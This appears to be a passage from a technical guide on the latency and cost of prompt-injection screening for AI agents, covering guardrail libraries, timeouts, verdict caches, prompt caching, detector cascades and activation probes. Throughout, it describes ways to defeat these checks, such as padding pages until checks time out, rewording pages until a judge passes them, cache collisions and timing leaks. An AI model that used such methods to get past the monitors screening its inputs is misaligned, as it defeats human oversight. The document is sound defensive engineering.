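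NeMo Guardrails has a speculative generation feature that starts the input check and the main model together. If the check finishes first and the input is unsafe, the library cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, the library holds the response until the check finishes. The only waste is the tokens generated for unsafe inputs. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, this works only for requests that don't stream their response, and it switches off when a check rewrites the input. A check that masks personal data, for example, has to finish before the model reads the text.

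LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that relays an application's requests to model providers. Its *Guardrails* describes a mode called `during_call` that also holds the response until the check is complete. *Custom Guardrail* adds that this mode can block a request but can't reliably edit it, for the same reason that NeMo turns speculation off. A tool output normally reaches the gateway in the agent's next request to the model, so a check on requests can cover it if the detector's integration supports this and no setting excludes tool messages from screening.

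Holding the response doesn't necessarily reduce the bill. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, about a hosted detector from the security company Gray Swan, explains that a positive verdict in `during_call` mode does not cancel the model call, so the operator pays for the complete response and then returns an error. LiteLLM therefore recommends checking before and after the call to block attacks, and keeping `during_call` for monitoring.

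Defaults vary even more for streamed responses. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock Guardrails scans each part of a response before releasing it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The asynchronous mode sends text immediately, blocks only what comes after the scan finds a problem, and can't mask sensitive information.

According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo by default sends output to the user in chunks of 200 tokens and checks each chunk after sending it. The library stops the stream if a check fails, but by then the user has received about 150 words, more than enough for a link that contains a stolen password. Operators can change one setting to have each chunk checked before it is sent.

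By default, an ordinary custom guardrail in LiteLLM checks a streamed response only after the user has received all of it, so it can log a problem but not block the response. Many built-in guardrails default to holding the entire response until it passes, which is safer but removes most of the benefit of streaming.

Checks on the main model's input and output can also miss what happens between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* includes sample code that adds blocking checks before and after each tool call. The code checks text parameters one at a time, so a tool with five of them waits for five checks before it can start. It also submits tool results to Bedrock as "output", so Bedrock applies the operator's output policies to them. An operator who copies the code should test whether those policies catch injections.

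AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that Bedrock can now check the inputs and outputs of tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's own code. This makes it harder for a developer to leave out a check by mistake, but the agent still has to wait for the check if the gateway is to block anything.

### When the verdict is late

An application that waits for a detector's verdict needs a deadline, because the detector can crash, lose its connection or take too long. Once the deadline passes, the application can either let the unchecked content through (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed).

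Defaults differ even within LiteLLM. With Gray Swan's detector, the gateway waits up to 30 seconds for a reply and lets the content through if none arrives. It also lets content through if the reply is unusable, such as a score outside the range from 0 to 1. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives a 10-second timeout for Palo Alto Networks' detector and says the gateway blocks content by default when the service is unavailable. For detectors that operators connect themselves, LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* says the gateway also blocks on any error by default, and warns that the permissive setting amounts to a complete bypass whenever the detector fails.

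Retries lengthen the wait. Each one gets the full timeout again, so

longest wait = timeout × (retries + 1)

With a 5-second timeout and one retry, a check can take up to 10 seconds. LiteLLM allows up to five retries, which would raise the maximum to 30 seconds. If the check runs while the agent spends 3 seconds planning, a 10-second check adds 7 seconds of latency.

The argument for letting content through when a check times out is that nearly all of it is harmless. If 1% of checks time out at random, a detector with 80% recall still catches 79.2% of injections. Holding the content is much more disruptive. If every timeout ended the run, a third of the example agent's runs would fail, and an outage at the detector's provider would stop every agent that depends on it. LiteLLM advises failing open (letting content through) only when availability matters more than security.

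The argument for holding the agent's next step when a check times out is that attackers can cause timeouts deliberately. OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable for agents that do authorized cybersecurity work. The same reasoning applies to any agent that can send data out or spend money, because an attacker who can make the detector fail doesn't need to word an injection to fool it.

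A very long input can make the detector miss its deadline. If an operator runs Prompt Guard 2 86M on one window at a time, at the 92.4 milliseconds per window that Meta reported, the detector can check 54 windows, or about 28,000 tokens, in 5 seconds. Some pages in *BrowseSafe*'s tests were much longer. With a 5-second deadline, an attacker could pad a page with harmless text until the check times out, and an application that fails open would then pass the whole page to the agent, including the injection.

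If the application fails closed, the same padding makes the agent wait until the deadline, and the application then blocks the page. An attacker who can post long comments on a popular forum could make its threads unreadable to agents. Long inputs also fill the queue for everyone who shares the detector. If an application fails open, a flood of long pages elsewhere could therefore let even a short injection through by delaying its check past the deadline.

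Scanning chunks in parallel makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them, because a long enough input can still use up the detector's capacity. NeMo's faster engine limits the number of requests in progress and rejects new ones when its queue is full. This keeps waits short, but a flood of long inputs could make the engine reject other users' requests.

A length limit is probably the simplest defense, as long as it applies to the agent as well as the detector. If the detector has checked only the first 20,000 tokens of a page, the agent should receive only those tokens until the detector has checked the rest. Separate queues for short and long texts would keep one huge page from delaying hundreds of small checks.

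An operator can also let the agent read the content after a timeout but, until the verdict arrives, block any action that sends data out or can't be undone. The agent could then summarize a public web page, provided the interface showing the summary doesn't load outside images, but an email would wait. If the verdict never comes, a person can decide whether to allow the action. OpenAI's SDK can save a paused run and resume it later from the same point, so an operator can hold an action for an hour without losing the agent's earlier work.

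## Reusing verdicts on repeated content

An application can save time by reusing verdicts on content it has already screened. If many agents read the same help page, the application can screen it once, store the verdict in a verdict cache and look it up the next time. A lookup is a hit if it finds a verdict and a miss if it doesn't.

### From text to stored verdict

With a verdict cache, a check has four steps:

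1. The application normalizes the text, for example by collapsing runs of spaces.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical texts and practically never the same for different ones.
3. It looks in the cache for a key made from the hash and the detector's settings.
4. On a hit, it returns the stored verdict. On a miss, it runs the detector and stores the result.

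NeMo Guardrails reuses verdicts this way for its own safety models. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, the library normalizes only whitespace and stores hashes instead of prompts.

More aggressive normalization can let injections bypass screening. Suppose the application strips timestamps before hashing but gives the agent the original page. An attacker who can write in the timestamp field could put an injection there, and the page would still match its harmless version. The application should therefore hash, screen and pass on the same text. It should also store only completed verdicts, because a timeout stored as "clean" would let the text through repeatedly.

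The key has to cover everything that could change the verdict:

| Part of the key | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Content | The verdict may belong to another text |
| Detector and version | An upgrade doesn't correct old mistakes |
| Threshold | A stricter setting has no effect on texts already seen |
| Policy or judge instructions | Texts that passed under the old rules still pass |
| User's task, if the detector reads it | An instruction that was harmless in one task passes in another |

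An application that stores the score instead of the verdict can leave out the threshold and apply it at each lookup.

In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 AI tools that search code for security flaws and found a cache whose key contained the exact request to the model but not the tool's version. The cache's entries never expired, so unchanged code kept its old "clean" verdict even after the tool's logic changed.

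Cisco's cache for LLM judges keys each verdict on the type of check, the judge model, the direction of the text (prompt, answer or tool call) and the content. Each entry also carries a generation number. When the operator reloads the settings, the software can raise the current number, which turns every older entry into a miss.

A judge that reads the user's task gets fewer cache hits because both the task and the content have to repeat. If 100 users with 100 different requests send agents to the same page, a detector that reads only the page runs once and gets 99 cache hits, while a task-aware judge runs 100 times.

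### What a hit is worth

The average cost of a check, in time or money, is

mean cost = lookup cost + (1 − hit rate) × check cost

Assume that a lookup takes 1 millisecond, which is plausible for a cache on a nearby server, and costs practically nothing. For the example agent's tool outputs, the formula gives:

| Check | No cache | 20% hits | 80% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, time per check | 18.4 ms | 15.7 ms | 4.7 ms |
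| Encoder, time per run | 0.74 s | 0.63 s | 0.19 s |
| 1.5-second judge, time per check | 1,500 ms | 1,201 ms | 301 ms |
| 1.5-second judge, time per run | 60 s | 48 s | 12 s |
| Haiku 5.5 with a 200-token answer, price per run | $0.012 | $0.0096 | $0.0024 |

At a 20% hit rate, caching the encoder's verdicts saves a tenth of a second per run, which hardly justifies maintaining the cache. A slow lookup could cancel the saving. The example configuration in SafeLLM's *L0* allows 200 milliseconds for a cache operation, about 11 times as long as the encoder's check.

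For the judge, even a 20% hit rate is worthwhile if the agent waits for each verdict. If the judge runs while the agent plans, its 1.5 seconds already add no delay, so the cache saves only money, about a cent per run at an 80% hit rate. Average latency also doesn't reflect the slow checks. At an 80% hit rate, one check in five still takes the full time, and the p95 latency of all checks is roughly the p75 of the misses.

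### Which content repeats

System prompts and tool descriptions stay the same from run to run until someone edits them. Shared documents and popular pages repeat across users. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) lists retries, polling and identical requests to several sub-agents as sources of exact repeats within a run.

Search results change with the query and the day. A page that shows the current time, a visitor count or new advertisements has a different hash on every visit, even if its article never changes. An application can get more cache hits by extracting the article and hashing only that text, as long as the agent also receives only the extracted text.

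Published percentages often don't show how many verdicts a prompt injection screener could reuse. The 87% hit rate in NVIDIA's documentation comes from a sample log line with 20 hits and 3 misses. Aion0, a developer blog, reports 98% at the 50th turn of a conversation for a scanner that looks for leaked data. That scanner receives the whole history with every request, so 49 of the 50 messages are old. An application that screens each tool output once, on arrival, doesn't have these repeats. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier studies of requests with shared openings, which are much more likely than identical texts. In those studies, 9% to 60% of requests shared an opening with another request from the same user, and up to 30% with one from a different user.

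None of these figures measures how often an agent's tool outputs repeat. Before building anything, an operator can measure this by logging a hash of every output for a week and counting the duplicates.

The hit rate also depends on the number of servers if each keeps its own cache. Suppose agents read a page eight times and the load balancer spreads the requests evenly over four servers. Each server has one miss and one hit, for a hit rate of 50%, whereas a single cache would have seven hits out of eight. NVIDIA suggests either sending identical requests to the same server or using one shared store, which adds a network trip to each lookup.

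### Whole documents, chunks and indexes

If a cache stores one verdict per document, the detector has to recheck a whole forum thread whenever someone adds a comment. With one verdict per chunk, it has to read only the chunks that changed. If each of the four windows in the example agent's tool output has an independent 80% chance of being in the cache, all four are there only 41% of the time.

Chunk caching saves more computation than time. On Addagada's card, a batch of eight windows took only 7 milliseconds longer than a single window, so finding seven of the eight in the cache saves at most 7 milliseconds.

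Chunk boundaries also affect the hit rate. Aion0 suggests cutting messages every 512 bytes, so that text added at the end leaves the earlier chunks unchanged. But a line inserted at the top shifts every later boundary, so every chunk misses the cache. Cutting at headings or paragraphs avoids most of these misses.

Harmless chunks can also combine into an injection. One paragraph could define "the usual step" as emailing the latest invoice to a certain address, and another, two pages later, could contain an instruction to carry out the usual step. Overlapping chunks help when a boundary splits a sentence, but not when the two parts are pages apart. The remedy is to block the text as soon as any chunk is flagged, but to clear it only after a detector has read the assembled version. For an encoder that reads 512 tokens at a time, chunk caching loses nothing, since the encoder never processes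 the whole document at once anyway.

Applications that answer questions from a company's documents usually split the documents into pieces and store them in a search index. They can screen each piece as they index it, when no user is waiting. Suppose the index holds 100,000 pieces of 2,048 tokens each. At $0.0003 per check with Haiku 5.5, screening them all costs $30. If agents retrieve 10,000 pieces a day, screening every retrieval costs $3 a day, so screening at indexing time pays for itself in ten days. Rescreening the index with a new detector version costs another $30.

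Caching verdicts at retrieval can cost even less than screening at indexing, because the application screens only the pieces that someone retrieves. Screening at indexing doesn't delay users, even if the judge needs 30 seconds. But the user's task isn't available to the judge at that stage, and a document can change later or enter the index by a route that skips the scan. An application can get most of both benefits by storing the indexing verdicts in the cache, hashing each piece again at retrieval, and screening any piece that has no current verdict.

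### When a stored verdict is wrong

An encoder gives the same text the same score every time, so caching its verdicts adds no misses until the operator upgrades the encoder. An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same text. If a judge catches a particular injection 80% of the time and 100 agents read the page, about 20 agents receive the injection without a cache. With a cache, all the agents reuse the first verdict, so there is an 80% chance that none receive the injection and a 20% chance that all of them do.

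The average is the same, but an attacker can improve their odds. Changing one harmless word on the page forces a new check, and on average one version in five gets a clean verdict. If the attacker can test the page with their own agent, they can find a version that passes and leave it online.

Expiry limits how long a wrong verdict is reused. Cisco's cache entries last 30 seconds by default, and those in SafeLLM's example last 24 hours. If an agent reads a page once a minute, one wrong verdict can cover about 1,440 reads in 24 hours, while a 30-second cache never gets a hit. KoreShield, which sells security software for language models, recommends short lifetimes for content that users write. Operators should also be able to delete an entry as soon as they learn of an attack. Because one verdict may be reused for thousands of reads, it makes sense to check more carefully, for example by using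 a stronger judge for popular pages.

Pages that change are a danger mainly when the cache looks up verdicts by URL. An attacker could publish a harmless page, wait for the clean verdict and then add the injection. Using a hash of the content as the key prevents this, provided the agent reads the copy that the application hashed and doesn't fetch the page again.

Some caches reuse a stored result when a new text is similar enough to an earlier one, which they judge by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, attacked caches of this kind that store a model's answers. They added suffixes to malicious prompts until the cache matched them to a victim's prompt, and reached a hit rate of 86%. A verdict cache would probably be at least as easy to fool, because adding one sentence to a long page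 barely changes its overall meaning.

Two defenses add a second check before the cache returns a stored answer. *LaCache* (2026) compares the opening of the stored answer with the opening of the answer the model would give now. *SafeCache*, the system in *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026), uses another model to check whether the stored answer is still valid, and generates a new one unless that model outputs exactly "VALID". Neither makes much sense for verdicts, and exact matching is the better remedy, because a verdict can be a single token and the second check would take about as much computation as running the judge again.

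### Prompt caching for judges

With prompt caching, a judge's provider stores the intermediate results of prefill for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins in exactly the same way. The judge still processes the new content and gives a new verdict, so the verdict can't be stale. Prompt caching can also be combined with a verdict cache, where it makes misses cheaper. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses prompt caching to reuse its first-stage prompt.

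A judge benefits from prompt caching when a long, fixed policy comes first and the content to screen comes last. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input for Haiku 5.5 at $0.01 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. For the larger GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI lists $2.00 for normal input and $0.10 for cached input. The table assumes a 4,000-token policy and a 10-token verdict.

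| Judge | Content | Price per 1,000 checks | With the policy cached | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 200 tokens | $0.43 | $0.07 | 85% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2,048 tokens | $0.61 | $0.25 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 200 tokens | $8.50 | $0.90 | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2,048 tokens | $12.20 | $4.60 | 62% |

Output gets no discount. If Haiku 5.5 writes 200 tokens of reasoning about the 200-token text, the saving falls from 85% to 69%.

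The first request costs more, because both providers charge 1.25 times the normal input price to write the policy to the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* notes that this pays off after one reuse. Caching cuts the cost of the example agent's 40 checks with Haiku from 2.4 cents to 1.0, including the first write. Anthropic keeps an entry for 5 minutes after its last use and OpenAI for at least 30 minutes, so the policy stays cached between checks that come every 3 seconds.

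The default settings can eliminate the saving from caching. Anthropic's automatic mode caches everything up to and including the last block of the prompt, which for a judge is the content that changes every time. The operator then pays the higher write price on every check and never gets a hit. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) warns of the same problem with tool results in an agent's prompts. Operators can avoid it by marking the end of the policy as the point where caching stops.

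Short policies can't be cached. The minimum is 512 tokens for Haiku 5.5 and 1,024 for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI calculates that, across ten requests, expanding a prompt opening of at least 221 tokens to 1,024 costs less than leaving it uncached. Liang and colleagues found that adding worked examples can lower recall, so an operator who uses them to reach the minimum should measure accuracy again.

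Prompt caching reduces cost more than latency. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) timed 4,096-token requests with 95% of the prompt already cached. On the provider Fireworks, the average time to the first token fell from 0.445 to 0.403 seconds. On Groq, cached requests were slower.

### Caches shared between customers

A fast verdict can reveal what other people have processed. If a verdict normally takes 1.5 seconds and arrives in a millisecond, somebody has already screened that exact text. A competitor could submit copies of a draft contract with different prices and see which one gets a fast verdict. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes the same leak in prompt caches, where an attacker can test guesses about how someone else's prompt begins.

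Fahey found that a relay service can reintroduce this leak after providers have closed it. Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI kept customers' prompt caches separate when Fahey called them directly. All three showed some sharing between accounts when called through OpenRouter, the relay that Liang and colleagues used for their judges, because OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own credentials. Every test request from one account hit cached text from another account on Groq, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI. The caches were separate again when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

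KoreShield recommends including the customer's account in the verdict cache key. This closes the leak and stops one customer from planting a wrong verdict that others receive, but every popular page must then be checked once for each customer who requests it. An operator could reasonably share verdicts on pages that anyone can open without logging in, and keep all other verdicts separate for each customer. A fast verdict on a shared page would still reveal that some customer had visited it, which may matter if the page is obscure.

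## A cheap check first, an expensive check when needed

A verdict cache saves nothing on text that hasn't been screened before. An operator can screen that text with a cascade, in which a cheap detector reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the first flags as suspicious. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, reviews the agent's actions in two stages.

### Pass, escalate or flag

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a cascade with two thresholds. Text passes if the cheap detector's score is at or below the lower threshold, and the application flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. The expensive detector decides anything in between. Some cascades have no upper threshold, so the cheap detector can clear a text or escalate it but can't block it.

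The average cost of a check, in time or money, is

mean cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *e* the escalation rate, the share of texts that get a second check. The table assumes an encoder that takes 18.4 milliseconds and costs $0.08 per 1,000 tool outputs, and a judge that takes 1.5 seconds and costs $0.30 per 1,000.

| Escalation rate | Mean time per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
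|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 ms | $0.09 |
| 10% | 168 ms | $0.11 |
| 20% | 318 ms | $0.14 |
| 50% | 768 ms | $0.23 |
| Judge alone | 1,500 ms | $0.30 |

A cascade saves money or time over running the expensive detector alone only if the escalation rate *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the price or latency of the cheap and expensive checks. Here, *e* must be below 73% to save money and below 99% to save time.

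In the formula, *c*₂ is the average cost of the escalated checks, which can differ from the average over all texts. For example, when Li used Jev to pre-screen requests for DeepSeek, the escalated requests cost more to review than the average request. Long tool outputs could also raise *c*₂ above the overall average if they set off more false alarms.

Some checks can also be slow even when the average is low. If 10% of checks escalate to the judge, those checks still take the judge's full time, so the p95 hardly improves. The p95 drops to roughly the encoder's time only when the escalation rate falls below 5%, and the p99 only when it falls below 1%.

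The main risk is that the first detector misses an attack, because the second detector checks only what the first one escalates. If the first detector escalates 95% of injections and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Improving the second detector can't raise recall above 95%.

### Why the first detector can raise many false alarms

When the first detector can't block anything, a false alarm only triggers a second check, and the user never notices it. The operator can therefore set a low threshold, which catches more attacks. Since nearly all text is harmless, the share of text sent to the second check is roughly the first detector's false-positive rate.

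At an FPR of 20%, a detector that blocked text on its own would interrupt the example agent about eight times in 40 tool calls. As the first stage of a cascade, it would instead send those eight harmless texts to the judge, which would cost about a quarter of a cent. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of them, the cascade's FPR is 20% × 5%, or 1%. However, the judge may well do worse on these texts than on ordinary text, because a second detector is more likely to wrongly flag text that the first one wrongly flagged.

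*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more a detector can catch at a lower threshold. The paper covers conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, not prompt injection. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the best activation probe caught only 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe caught far more at an FPR of 20% to 40%. That many false positives would be unacceptable in a detector that blocks users but may be fine in a first stage.

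In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked only the 40% of conversations about which the probe was least certain. The cascade did as well as the same model checking every conversation. But they treated the scores closest to the median as the least certain, and half of their test conversations were high-stakes. In production, where injections are rare, the text with the median score is harmless. An operator who copied this rule would escalate ordinary pages instead of the most suspicious ones, so it is better to escalate the texts with the highest scores.

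### Activation probes: reusing the main model's work

The cheapest first stage is usually an activation probe. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates the list at every layer. A linear probe, the simplest type, computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is a hidden state, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a constant and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the products.

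The probe adds very little work because it reads hidden states that the main model has to compute anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. For the example agent's tool output, that comes to 0.8 billion operations, compared with 352 billion for an 86-million-parameter encoder.

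Some probes need even less computation. The probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads the hidden state from one layer at one position, just before the agent starts its reply. That state already reflects the preceding text, so a single reading covers the whole tool output. With 4,096 numbers per state, this takes about 8,000 operations.

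Probes slow a model noticeably when an operator runs many elaborate ones, but detecting injections alone takes only one or a few. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 probes at once on one A100 inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The paper's own probes, which are small logic rules, kept 97% to 98% of the model's normal throughput. Heavier designs that read every layer and token kept 66% to 81%. Every design caused little slowdown when the probes read only one layer at the last token. Many of the probes were synthetic or had random weights, so the test measures throughput and not accuracy.

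A probe can score a text only after the main model has processed it. Dong and colleagues compute the score during prefill, before the agent writes its first token, so the application can still stop the agent from acting on an injection. By then the tool output is already in the model's context, so the application has to remove it, as with any check that runs during planning.

If the probe escalates a text, the judge can run while the agent plans. A judge that finishes within that time adds no delay, so the probe saves only money, by making the judge run less often.

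The second stage can be a warning to the model instead of another detector. In the defense that Dong and colleagues built, the system inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe score is high. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the share of successful attacks from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. The warning takes a few extra tokens instead of a call to another model.

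### What injection probes learn

Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested the probes on AgentDojo tasks, attacks and agent instructions left out of training. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an injection scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

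These scores make the probes look better than they are. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, point out that the cases without an injection came from other moments in attacked runs, such as before the injection arrived. A probe can therefore do well by recognizing the stage of the conversation. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model.

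They then tested probes at the same moments in runs with no attack, and on two kinds of harmless text that resemble an injection. They also trained a new probe with examples of this kind, which they call matched negatives. The table gives the median share of texts flagged across six models, at the default threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications are those included in the probe's training data.

| Text at the same point in the task | Standard probe, familiar | New probe, familiar | Standard probe, unfamiliar | New probe, unfamiliar |
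|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tool output | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

A first stage that escalates 80% of clean outputs is close to useless, because with a 1.5-second judge behind it, the average check still takes 1.2 seconds. At an escalation rate of 17%, the average is about 0.26 seconds. The new probe also uses a different training method, but the new data accounts for most of the improvement. A probe trained with the new method on the old data still flagged 59% of clean outputs in familiar applications.

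The default threshold is a poor choice for either probe. Kale and Vishwanath also set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the new probe flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. In unfamiliar applications, the new probe flagged 82% and the standard probe 80%. The new training method caught only 69% there when used with the old data, so the new data still helped.

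This threshold makes a cascade very cheap. Suppose 1% of a million tool outputs contain attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe sends the judge about 9,900 harmless outputs and at most 10,000 attacks. At $0.0003 per check, the judge costs at most $6, compared with $300 if it read every output.

Neither study optimized attacks to lower the probe's score. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled the agent. In a separate test, they added a sentence to the injections telling the model not to encode any awareness of them, and the probes for the two models tested still had an AUROC of at least 0.956. Kale and Vishwanath cite earlier work in which attackers crafted inputs to make hidden states look harmless, but they don't test such attacks themselves.

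### Who can use a probe, and when it goes stale

Only those who run the main model, including model providers and operators who host open models, can read its hidden states. A company that calls a model through a provider's API generally can't add its own probe, although the provider may run one. Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

Dong and colleagues worked around this by having Qwen3-8B read conversations from other models and applying Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting hidden states. That probe detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes. But a second model has to read the text, so the check takes about as much compute as running an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes a single token.

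A probe also depends on the exact version of the main model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in various ways and retested the unchanged probes. After quantization, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% of cases it ended below 0.70.

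The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal data had large drops in 57% of cases, and probes for whether a model would refuse a request had them in 8%. None of the four types was meant to detect injections, so the rate for injection probes is unknown. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 stale cases that needed it by realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, without labeled examples. Operators should therefore retest a probe after every fine-tuning run, but they may not have to retrain it.

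An encoder or a separate judge doesn't have this problem, because it reads text. A stale probe can also go unnoticed, because the attacks it misses don't appear in the second detector's logs. *Send a SCOUT First* recommends watching the escalation rate for signs of drift. Measuring the rate requires no labels. A sudden change is a good reason to test the first stage again, but a steady rate doesn't prove that the first stage still catches attacks.

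### Two cascades from model providers

The most detailed cost figures for cascades come from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's study is about detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful information it should withhold), and Google's is about detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither study tests prompt injection.

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Cunningham and colleagues later compared a system of that generation with three replacements: a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, and two cascades.

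| System | Compute, previous system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

In the first cascade, a small classifier checks everything and escalates about 10% to a larger one that costs three times as much. If the larger classifier costs 1 per check, the small one costs 0.33 and the escalations add 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the escalation rate would save only about 12%, so the best way to reduce the cost is to make the first stage cheaper.

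Only part of the compute saving in the table comes from the cascade itself. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage model alone accounts for a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for adding the small classifier. The formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

The second cascade replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the main model's hidden states as it generates text. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving. The system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

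The paper's overhead figures of 27.8% and 3.5% are relative to Anthropic's previous classifiers, not the main model. If those classifiers still added 23.7% to the main model's cost, the probe cascade would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the models changed between the two studies.

The cheaper systems don't seem easier to break. Anthropic's testers found serious jailbreaks at nearly the same rate with the first cascade as with the exchange classifier. The rate was lower with the probe cascade, but it was based on only one jailbreak, too few to show a real improvement. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe cascade flagged 0.05% of requests without blocking anyone.

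When the probe escalates, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, so averaging a probe's score with a classifier's cancels more mistakes. An operator whose judge returns a score could try combining scores the same way when screening for injections.

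Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and Flash's classification otherwise. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade did about as well as Flash at a much lower cost.

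The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending all of them. The 8% and 1/50 figures may come from different thresholds. The prompts sent to Flash may also have been much shorter than average, which is plausible because some prompts in the test had up to a million tokens.

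Long inputs are difficult for probes. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long text, and one such probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. An injection in one comment on a long web page poses a similar problem, so an operator should test a probe on full-length pages.

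The cost formula also applies to injections, but the detection rates don't. Even on cyber misuse, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model disguised as part of a story, and Flash missed 21%.

### Choosing detectors for each text

A fixed cascade always runs the same cheap detector first, so it misses every attack that this detector confidently passes. *Send a SCOUT First* raises this objection and tests an alternative on 255 prompt injection attacks and 195 harmless texts. A small encoder classifier caught every attack that tried to misuse a tool, while a GPT-4o judge missed 21% of them. But the encoder missed 36% of attacks with hidden instructions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

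The paper's system, SCOUT, chooses detectors separately for each text:

1. It finds the most similar texts in a set of 400 examples and looks up how each detector did on them.
2. A 4-billion-parameter language model uses these records to predict which detectors will be right about the new text and how long each will take.
3. The small detectors that it expects to be right run in parallel and vote.
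4. If the vote is too close, SCOUT calls GPT-4o, unless it expects GPT-4o to be wrong.

The table compares SCOUT with GPT-4o on every text and with two simpler cascades that use the same detectors.

| Defense | Attacks missed | Harmless texts passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every text | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| Cascade without the predictor | 9.0% | 93.3% | 463 s |
| Cascade with equal votes | 7.8% | 93.3% | 516 s |
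| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

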